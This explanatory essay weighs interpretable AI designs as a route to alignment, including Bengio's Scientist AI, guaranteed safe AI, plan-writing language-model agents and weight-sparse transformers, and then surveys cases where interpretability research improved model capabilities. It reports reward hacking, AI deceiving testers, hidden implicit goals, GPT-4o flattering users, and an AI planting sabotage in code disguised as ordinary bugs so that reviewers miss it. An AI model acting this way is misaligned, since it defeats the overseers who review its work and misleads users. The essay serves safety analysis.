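Scientist AI, a design led by deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. In the version described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a world model generates theories about what causes what, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. People can read the theories and ask for more detailed explanations of any part. But the inference machine is a neural network, and according to the paper, its quick, intuitive answers will probably remain mostly uninterpretable, like a physicist's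 intuitions about flowing water.

The latest version relies even less on reading the network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train a Predictor on statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it treats people's goals as facts to explain instead of goals to adopt. Training never rewards it for what its answers cause in the world. Ordinary code that people can audit then decides whether to release an answer or take an action, using the Predictor to estimate the danger. It blocks the action if

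log-odds(harm if the system acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

If acting would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference in natural logs is about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block the action.

This changes the four-step argument considerably, because it tries to prevent bad goals from forming instead of finding and repairing them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to be wrong about 50 questions, and each error had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the probability would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. The danger is that a single cause could produce all 50 errors. Their proof relies on training not pushing towards such a cause, and on dangerous patterns being rare among networks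 before training. They haven't yet supplied an algorithm for sorting claims from facts, and their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the Predictor.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, but the system would still need independent verification and operational controls.

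Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as a family of proposals that each have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For example, the verifier might prove that the coin agent reaches the coin in every level the game's rules allow.

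The AI can stay completely opaque. People don't have to understand the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that is far too long to read. If this worked, nobody would need to look inside the AI at the second and fourth steps. But proofs about large networks are extremely hard to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that formal verification is often difficult even for relatively simple programs. One option they mention is to replace networks with code that is easier to verify, which would mean returning to readable designs.

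People do have to trust the world model, so the authors want it to be interpretable where possible. Its errors can add up quickly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that it shows to be safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%. An ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%.

A model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews the research on this and finds that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or carrying out an action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic version of their world model as they learn, so that a verifier can analyse it. This is mostly a research programme so far, though parts of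 it have worked separately.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, and they doubt that it could also be interpretable. They propose a model that includes a range of things a person might do, and they would require the AI to be safe in every case. The wider the range, the fewer actions the AI can take. For example, a household robot might be unable to hand anyone a kitchen knife, because the range could include that person using it to hurt someone.

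### Agents that write down their plans

Language-model agents are the only one of these designs that companies already use widely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that they are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The models inside them solve "human-comprehensible tasks", such as summarising a page or choosing the next step in a plan, and pass on results that people can read.

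Christiano expects an agent to choose steps that a person would approve of, given the goal, so nobody has to turn the goal into a numerical score, which an AI might maximise in unwanted ways. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with weaker models. He thinks a model is less likely to deceive its developers when they rely more on human-designed interfaces and less on training one complex model end to end. Dividing a task into steps also gives people more places to intervene.

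Christiano doesn't make the same claim for agents that developers optimise end to end, or for systems in which each call to the model is a tiny part of a larger computation. That exception now covers many systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that developers typically train modern agents to maximise reward, and that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in the way it is scored, is commonplace. Christiano had thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. An agent trained on results can still write its plans in English, but the training rewards plans that work, whether or not they tell a reader what the agent is doing.

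Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further than Christiano and estimate how much such agents should lower the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent has a backstory, goals and a stream of memories, all in ordinary English. A language model reads these and writes a plan for the day. If an agent's goal is to open chests and it has a record that keys are useful for this, it will collect as many keys as it needs, whereas some agents that researchers trained with rewards went on collecting keys as an end in itself. People can also find out what a Smallville agent's goals are by reading its files.

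The two philosophers start from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk into a chain of claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that AGI exists and the earlier claims are true. They say that language-model agents should lower the total by about one order of magnitude. In their first numerical example, they divide the probability of two claims by ten and that of another by two:

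| Claim | Carlsmith | Revised | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI of similar ability | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 2 |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| **All four** | **0.0988** | **0.000494** | **200** |

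The arithmetic is right, but the risk falls from about 10% to 0.05%, a 200-fold reduction. Their more modest example halves the first and third probabilities and reduces the second by a quarter, which gives 1.9%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate. Neither example produces an order-of-magnitude reduction, which would fall between the two.

Reducing several probabilities for the same reason is also a problem. Honest written plans make AGI easier to align and make it easier for people to catch it seeking power, but both benefits disappear if the plans are misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plans don't help, so Carlsmith's numbers still apply, and a 90% chance that the revised numbers apply. The risk is then 0.1 × 9.88% + 0.9 × 0.05%, or about 1.03%. That happens to be close to the claimed reduction, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case in which the plans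 can't be trusted.

They do consider this case, and argue that the model inside an agent doesn't know it is controlling one, so it has no reason to mislead anybody. They also argue that the model couldn't follow a secret long-term plan without leaving notes in the agent's readable memory. The first point fits Smallville better than it fits models trained specifically to act as agents. The second holds up better, provided people can recognise such a note when they read it.

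### Understanding the parts without understanding the whole

James Payor objected that people still wouldn't understand an AGI built from understandable components. Even two simple parts can show what he means. Suppose two booksellers each use a one-line pricing program. Each day, the first program sets its price to 0.998 times the second's, and the second then sets its price to 1.27 times the first's. Each line is clear and looks harmless, but together they raise the price by about 27% a day, so a $50 book costs more than $1 million after six weeks.

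In this case, someone who reads both lines can predict the result. With 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs to consider, plus effects that involve three or more parts. To make this manageable, engineers limit how the parts can affect each other. They state what each part may receive and what it must deliver, then use these statements to prove properties of the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues call this compositional reasoning and acknowledge that many AI components have no precise statement of what they should do. Sometimes the whole is easier to specify than the parts. Nobody can define mathematically what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car doesn't hit anything.

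Proofs of this kind cover only the properties people thought to specify. A planner good at finding routes to a goal may find one that involves deceiving its operators, even if none of its components was designed for deception. Gédéon and Segerie assume they can neglect what they call deep deception. The only way they know to rule it out for a general superhuman system is to write formal proofs inside giant simulations. They think the worry is probably overestimated. But the possibility that an AI will deceive its testers is one of the main reasons to want an interpretable one, so this assumption leaves some of the hardest cases out of the argument.

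### Goals that no line of code contains

Another objection is that there may be no goal to read. The coin agent could consist of three rules: jump over gaps, climb walls, and otherwise move right. Together these rules take the agent to the end of the level, but none of them specifies a target, so someone who searched the code for a stored goal would not find one.

People reading the rules could still learn what they need to know. None of the rules mentions the coin, so the agent can't be looking for it and will go past it if somebody moves it. The second step requires understanding a system well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations, and people can sometimes do that without finding a goal. The objection is much stronger when the rules refer to unlabelled entries like those in Byrnes's table, because readers then know how the agent chooses its movements but not where it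 will go.

A language-model agent's goals are written in a file in plain English, but the model that reads the file may have other goals from its training. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency and warn that it may not be detectable from what a system says. If the model has such goals, editing the file would change its instructions but not those goals.

### Too much code to check

Carefully reading Gédéon and Segerie's 100 million lines of code once, at 200 lines an hour, would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but it couldn't assume that its reviewers would notice every fault, particularly if the AI that wrote the code was trying to hide one.

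A commenter on the Constructability proposal mentions the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent but do something malicious. They can often disguise the malicious part as an ordinary mistake. The commenter concludes that reviewers would have to exclude all bugs to exclude malicious code.

Suppose reviewers catch 99% of planted faults. If the AI that writes the code plants 500, at least one will almost certainly get through. But the reviewers will probably catch the first one, and if they recognise it as sabotage, they can stop using that AI. If they think it is a mistake, they may fix it and carry on.

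A second reviewer helps only if it misses different things. If each of two reviewers misses one fault in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same faults. In the comments, one of the proposal's authors says they had mainly been thinking of using the same model to review the code, partly because a weaker reviewer might make the system less safe.

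The same commenter suggests allowing only code that is easy to check. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has rules like this, which require a fixed limit on how many times each terminating loop can repeat and forbid functions from calling themselves. Automatic tools can then establish facts about a program that are impossible to establish about programs in general. Nobody knows whether an AGI could be written under such rules. The QuickSort that started this discussion would break them in its usual form, because it calls itself.

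### Finding a bad goal without having a better one

Even if people find a bad goal, they may not know what to replace it with. The correct target for the coin agent is obvious, but nobody can write down everything an AGI should and shouldn't do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. Midas soon understood exactly what was wrong with his wish, but that wasn't enough for him to word a safe one.

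People don't always need a complete replacement, since they could leave the AI switched off, remove one ability, or give it a narrower task. Bengio's design would also block an action if it were too dangerous under any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the safety rules, so people wouldn't have to agree on one perfect rule first. All of these measures make the AI less useful. They reduce the overall risk only if its developers accept that loss and competitors don't deploy a similar system without the restrictions.

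A repair also has to last, and mishka worried that a property people force onto a self-modifying AI would disappear as the AI changed. Another commenter on Mayer's QuickSort post, who works on interpretable machine learning, hopes that engineers could study self-modification in readable systems too weak to be dangerous and learn which constraints survive. For example, researchers could let a weak system rewrite any of its code except the part that holds its goals, record 10,000 edits, and read the ones that changed how it pursued those goals. The commenter also suspects that some mechanisms that keep a self-modifying system working would help keep it aligned, which would give developers a practical reason to include them.

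This experiment would be much harder to run on an opaque network, because researchers could see that millions of weights had changed but often not what the change meant. The results would be most convincing if they showed why a constraint held. A weak system might leave its goals alone only because it never found a way around the restriction, and a stronger one might quickly find one.

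## Past cases in which understanding networks led to better ones

If understanding a system makes it easier to improve, there should already be cases in which somebody learned how a network worked and then built a better one. People on both sides of the argument cite a handful. A convincing case must meet four conditions. The insight must come from looking inside a network, since developers also learn a great deal by comparing test scores. It must change a design. The change must last in larger and later models, because many improvements to small networks vanish in bigger ones. The change must also come sooner than trial and error would have produced it.

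Nobody can rerun history to check the last condition. If interpretability researchers find a design in March and somebody else would have found it by experiment in September, the researchers have brought it forward by six months, and that is all they deserve credit (or blame) for. Suppose k other teams are looking for the same kind of improvement, and each finds such things at an average rate of λ per year. The expected wait until one of them succeeds is

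1 / (k × λ)

With ten teams and a rate of 0.2, the wait is half a year. How much that matters depends on the design. If a design cuts the computing power needed to train a model by 20%, while other discoveries halve the requirement every year, the saving is worth log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, years of ordinary progress. Developers would be about four months ahead of where they would have been without it, and would keep that lead for about six months.

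### Seeing what an image classifier missed

In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues won ImageNet, the main image recognition competition, with a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each one responds at each place. Their entry's top five guesses left out the right label for 16.4% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

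It wasn't clear why the network worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without knowing this, developers could only improve networks by trial and error. They built a second network that ran the first one's operations backwards. They picked one filter's response, set every other response in that layer to zero, and used the second network to trace it back to the pixels that had caused it. This produced a picture of what the filter had reacted to.

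The pictures revealed two faults. The filters in the first layer responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. The network moved its first-layer filters four pixels at a time. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every five pixels look just like stripes that repeat every 20. Samples taken every two pixels can tell them apart. Zeiler and Fergus halved the step to two pixels and shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7.

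A single network's top-five error fell from 18.1% to 16.5% on the validation images. With five networks combined, the error on the test images was 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for the original. Their best figure, 14.8%, needed a sixth network with larger middle layers, which they had found by trying different sizes. The redesigned network also had full connections in three layers that were only partly connected in the original, because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split theirs across two graphics chips. So even the drop to 15.3% may not be due entirely to the visualisations.

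Other teams beat this result in the 2013 competition, but the design choice remained in use. ResNet, a very widely used image network from 2015, also begins with 7 × 7 filters that move two pixels at a time. Vision transformers later dropped this design, and many of them cut the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels instead.

*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) credits visualisation for the improvement and concludes that visualisation can expose faults in a design. That seems right, but trial and error would probably have found the same fix quickly. Zeiler and Fergus took about 12 days to train one network on one graphics chip, so someone with 15 chips could have tried every combination of five filter sizes and three step sizes in the same time.

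### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The best-known case began with Anthropic's research on transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the text so far is

Tam Ostrow sat down . Then Tam

and the model has to predict the next token. "Ostrow" is a good guess even if the model has never come across the name before. Two heads can produce it together. A head in an early layer notes, at each position, which token came just before, so the position of "Ostrow" now carries the information "preceded by Tam". At the second "Tam", a head in a later layer looks for a position with exactly that note, finds "Ostrow" and copies it. The later head is the induction head. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it can't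 do the job without the earlier one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the discovery a landmark in transformer interpretability.

Induction heads may explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. They appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves. Disabling them in small attention-only models makes in-context learning worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposes that related heads, which match similar rather than identical tokens, are responsible for most in-context learning in large models too, but describes the evidence for this as "preliminary and indirect".

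Other researchers soon used the idea to work on a different problem. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2,000 tokens to 64,000 makes it about 1,000 times as expensive. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ
yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the input, x the summary and y the output. Over the same range, the compute needed for training rises only about 47-fold. But these models were worse at language than transformers, and it wasn't clear whether this was because of the design or just because people had put less effort into it.

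*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) compared state space models with attention models on two tiny tests. In the induction test, a model sees a special marker, later sees it again, and has to give the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Small attention models got 100% on both. The two state space models got 35.6% and 6.8% on the induction test, where guessing gets 5%, and 86% and 78% on recall. The researchers concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens from different parts of the text.

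They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. Leaving out some detail, it computes

output = Q × memory(previous(K) × V)

where Q, K and V are three signals that the layer derives from the input. Suppose the layer has to learn that "a" goes with "3". When "3" arrives, the inner part still holds the token before it. If that token was "a", the multiplication lets "3" into a long-term memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication lets "3" out. This is much the same procedure as the two attention heads carry out, but without comparing every pair of tokens.

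H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests. It also did better than older state space models on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Among models with about 125 million weights, a transformer reached 20.6, the better of the older state space models reached 24.0, and H3 reached 21.0, closing almost 90% of the gap between the other two.

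Fu and colleagues' main result came from a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers and beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But when they added two attention layers to an older state space model, which had failed the induction test badly, it reached 19.8. Nearly all the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, and very little from the part inspired by induction heads. The hybrids also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That gain comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before anybody discovered induction heads.

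*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) extended these tests to longer texts and larger vocabularies, and used them to choose between designs. Its layer, Hyena, alternates between long filters that run over the whole text and multiplications that depend on the input. On recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%, while none of the other attention-free designs scored above 2.3%. The tests also ranked the designs in the same order as ordinary language modelling did, so they had some value for predicting performance on real text.

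Poli and colleagues report that Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less training computation in models with about 355 million weights. Hyena's perplexity was 9.2 and the transformer's was 9.1. The next smaller size showed almost no saving. Hyena was 100 times as fast as an efficient version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it became faster only when texts reached somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

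There is good evidence that interpretability influenced this work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* mentions two capabilities papers, almost certainly these two, whose authors confirmed that the research on induction heads had been a core motivation. It is less clear that they needed that research. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall test to a paper from 2016, six years before the work on induction heads, and anyone trying to find out why state space models were bad at language could have used it. The later research added a reason to think that this test mattered.

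### What became of the recall tests

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, and *Zoology* (2023) found one reason. On real text, models in the same family as Hyena still performed worse than attention models, and recall of things mentioned earlier in the text accounted for 82% of the difference. An attention model with 70 million weights was better at this recall than a newer type of model with 1.4 billion weights. This was surprising because the newer designs had passed the recall tests. But those tests involved recalling one item at the end, while a model processing real text has to look up many things at many different points. Researchers responded with harder tests, which designers of efficient models have used since.

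H3 has descendants in commercial use. In 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model whose input determines what it keeps in memory. Its basic block combines a simplified H3 layer with another standard component, and Dao and Gu tried Mamba on a version of the induction test. In 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H used Mamba's successor in place of most attention layers.

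At least two production models from 2025 descend from this line of work, though the connection is weak. Most of what Mamba needed came from older research on state space models. Research on induction heads contributed a test and part of the reason for multiplying signals together. Both companies also kept some attention layers, probably because those are still better at exact recall. It isn't known whether any of the strongest models use layers derived from this work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish those designs.

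### Attention sinks and gates

A better case for a lasting effect comes from an odd habit of attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score s and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so an induction head still has to attend to some token when there is no earlier copy of the current one and no token is useful.

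In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models put much of this spare attention on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. Developers had tried to save memory on long texts by discarding the oldest tokens, and the finding explained why models started producing nonsense as soon as the first ones were gone. Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens, discarded the other old ones as before, and got models to run stably over as many as four million tokens.

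That changed how people run models, and OpenAI later changed the design itself. In gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, each attention head has an extra learned number b and adds exp(b) to the denominator when it computes attention weights. If four tokens all score 0, the ordinary rule gives each of them 25%. With b = 2, each gets about 9%, and the remaining 65% goes unused. OpenAI compares this to attention sinks in its description of the models.

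Alibaba's Qwen team used a different method, also in 2025. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. When a head's output isn't useful, the network can set its gate close to 0. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Training became more stable, and the models performed better on texts longer than those they had trained on. Ordinary performance improved only modestly, by at most about 0.2 in perplexity and two points on a widely used knowledge test. In September 2025, the team put the gate into Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion weights.

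The Qwen team found the best gate by comparing more than 30 variants, on models with up to 15 billion weights and as many as 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. They then looked inside the models to work out why it helped, and part of the explanation was that the sinks had disappeared. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s. This looks more like trial and error followed by understanding than like researchers understanding sinks and designing a gate to remove them, although the team knew what to look for because it already knew about sinks. OpenAI's extra number is a stronger example of understanding leading to a better network because it addresses the known cause directly, but it is a very small change that an engineer could have tried without knowing about sinks.

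*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a similar example from image models. Researchers noticed that vision transformers were storing information about the whole picture in dull patches of background. They added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the models improved. Meta has kept registers in later versions of its image models. This small change may be the best example, because it's hard to see why anybody would have added blank tokens without first noticing how the models were using those patches.

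### Why Chinchilla is a doubtful example

People who worry about capability externalities sometimes cite Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Developers had been making models much larger without giving them much more text. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared how well they predicted it. They concluded that developers should increase size and text in equal proportion. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

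6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³. Chinchilla was clearly better, though its training used a similar amount of computation.

The Chinchilla result was an important discovery about language models, and other developers soon used it. But the researchers only trained models and measured their errors, which they could have done even if nobody had ever examined a neuron. If that counts as interpretability, so does almost any careful experiment. Chinchilla is, if anything, evidence that developers can make large gains without understanding what their networks compute.

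### The dispute over H3

In September 2023, a LessWrong post called *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described the danger of publishing interpretability research as mostly theoretical until H3, its first real example. The post's author didn't expect H3 or Hyena to bring AGI much closer and thought such designs were unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the danger more seriously because of the papers.

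One commenter, probably Lawrence Chan, who had written about the question with Hobbhahn, thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers had credited interpretability for improvements before, but as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or still helped at larger scales. He saw this as an instance of the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human insight. Asked for exceptions besides attention, the obvious one, he named shortcuts between layers, better ways of encoding each token's position, and a method of keeping signals at a steady size. He added that because so few improvements last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could still have a very large effect.

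Potts disputes the appeal to the Bitter Lesson. Early transformers labelled each token with its absolute position in the text, and bigger models wouldn't have made this work for very long texts. Researchers studied what the models had learned and found better schemes, which helped make today's long inputs possible. These schemes don't build in any human knowledge of the subject matter, so there's no reason to expect scale to make them obsolete. But Potts counts a lot of informal analysis as interpretability, including work that relied on intuition and rough experiments. Counting this work adds many more successes, but makes it harder to say what developers would have done without interpretability.

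| Case | Did the insight come from internals? | Did it change a design? | Did the change last at scale? | Did it arrive sooner than by trial and error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's classifier | Yes | Yes | For some years | By weeks or months |
| H3 and Hyena | Partly | Yes | Only through descendants such as Mamba | Unclear, as the recall test dates from 2016 |
| Extra term in gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
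| Qwen's gate | Partly, since much of the explanation came afterwards | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Registers in image models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Chinchilla | No | It changed the balance of size and training text | Yes | Researchers found it by experiment |

The claim that nothing had persisted was fair for language models in 2023 but is now too strong. Companies have since released large models with design changes partly influenced by the study of attention sinks, and others whose designs derive partly from H3. The gains are small, and none is close to the tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan think a breakthrough in understanding superposition might bring.

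These cases also suggest that a useful improvement can require little understanding. None of these researchers understood a network nearly well enough to rewrite it by hand, which is Lucius's standard. Zeiler and Fergus needed only pictures of two layers, and the research on sinks explained one behavior of attention heads. That fits the worry that capabilities will benefit before alignment does. Engineers would probably find more faults of this kind in a system designed to be readable, but they would gain less from fixing each one if people had already designed the parts sensibly.

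A commenter on the H3 post thought that more and better papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than had used it for alignment. Others pointed to alignment techniques that had come from interpretability, such as steering a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity, or editing a fact it had stored. In August 2025, Potts, who is generally enthusiastic about interpretability, could list several ways it had improved models but no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without analysing the model's internals.

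### Counting the influence of interpretability research

Famous cases are a poor sample because people remember the successes. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues looked at a whole field. They collected all the papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability, and read the titles and abstracts of 556 influential or influenced papers.

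"From Insights to Actions" found that researchers outside interpretability pay attention to it. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other areas. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, where 50% would mean no difference. Of the survey respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Only nine of the 138 respondents said it didn't affect their work.

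Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, those who read a lot of it and those who often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. 31% said it wasn't important for the engineering of large language models, which is the area that matters most for capabilities. That was the highest figure for any of the five areas in the survey.

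Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third (more than 150) proposed a new method. Many of these methods were for reducing bias or giving models better examples in their input. New architectures and training methods were less common. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, datasets and methods, 28 didn't draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably doesn't drive the most influential work, though the other 22 papers did draw heavily on some of it.

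Their definition of interpretability is much wider than the one that matters here. It includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, so a study that only tested a model's answers would count. But they didn't collect papers from the big machine learning conferences or the blog posts where Anthropic and others publish much of their mechanistic work. A program sorted most of the papers by subject, and on two sets of papers with known labels it was right about interpretability 78% and 88% of the time. The survey may also have attracted people who already liked the subject. Doctoral students made up 41% of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher.

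Mosbach and colleagues found that other papers cite influential interpretability work mostly as background. A team that found a better design by trying 30 variants might cite a paper on attention sinks to explain the result. That citation would look the same as one from a team that got the idea from the paper. Citations can also miss influence, such as when an engineer at an AI company reads about a fault in attention heads and fixes it in an unpublished model. Even perfect citation data couldn't measure how much sooner an improvement arrived because of interpretability work.

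Interpretability research can also influence capabilities through teaching, which citations don't capture. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one person argued that machine learning courses often use the work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and that this suggests his work makes people better engineers. Another thought that teachers choose it because it is interesting and well presented. They discussed a bet on whether good engineers, asked for the ten most useful things to read, would include anything by Olah. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against.

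## Experiments with AI systems built to be readable

Zeiler and Fergus's classifier and the models with attention sinks were opaque networks that researchers analysed after training. Researchers have also built systems to be readable from the start, which lets them measure how much performance they lose, or how much extra computing power they need, when they make a system interpretable. A few of these systems can also change their own code, so they give some idea of whether readable parts make an AI more "foomable".

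Byrnes thinks a working AGI written in readable code would save computing power, but Casper says more interpretable networks usually perform worse.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons do several jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by removing nearly all the connections. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

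The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

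One circuit with nine connections determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets but averages the detector's value over the text instead of adding it up. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model gets it right. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit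 and then found that the model made it. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

That is a small example of what both sides expect. By reading the network, researchers found a fault that a tester might not have thought of, and an engineer would know the model should count instead of average. The researchers also learned something about ordinary models, so a readable system can help people improve opaque ones even if nobody uses it for anything else.

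Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day.

Sparse models built to be readable need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If training an ordinary model cost $50 million, training a similarly capable sparse model would cost $5 billion to $50 billion. If other discoveries halve the computing power required every year, a developer who switched to sparse models would fall behind by about seven to ten years.

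Better software could make these models more efficient, but some of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units, which work on solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on its other units. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. During training, the chip also has to calculate an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which to keep. Gao and colleagues think these models will probably never match the most capable models.

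The researchers also couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the size limit and the extra computing power as unsolved.

Training readable models is inefficient, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around this. Researchers could find more efficient training methods, or they could extract sparse circuits from ordinary models. The OpenAI researchers have started on the second by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, that model became much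 more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on colons, worked less well.

### How much of a sparse network people can read

Small circuits are only useful if they show what the network actually does. In a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also find circuits that weren't really there.

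The original task was to choose between "he" and "she", which needed a circuit of about ten nodes. In the clearest test, the researcher changed the correct answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this pattern from ordinary text, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word more than 95% of the time.

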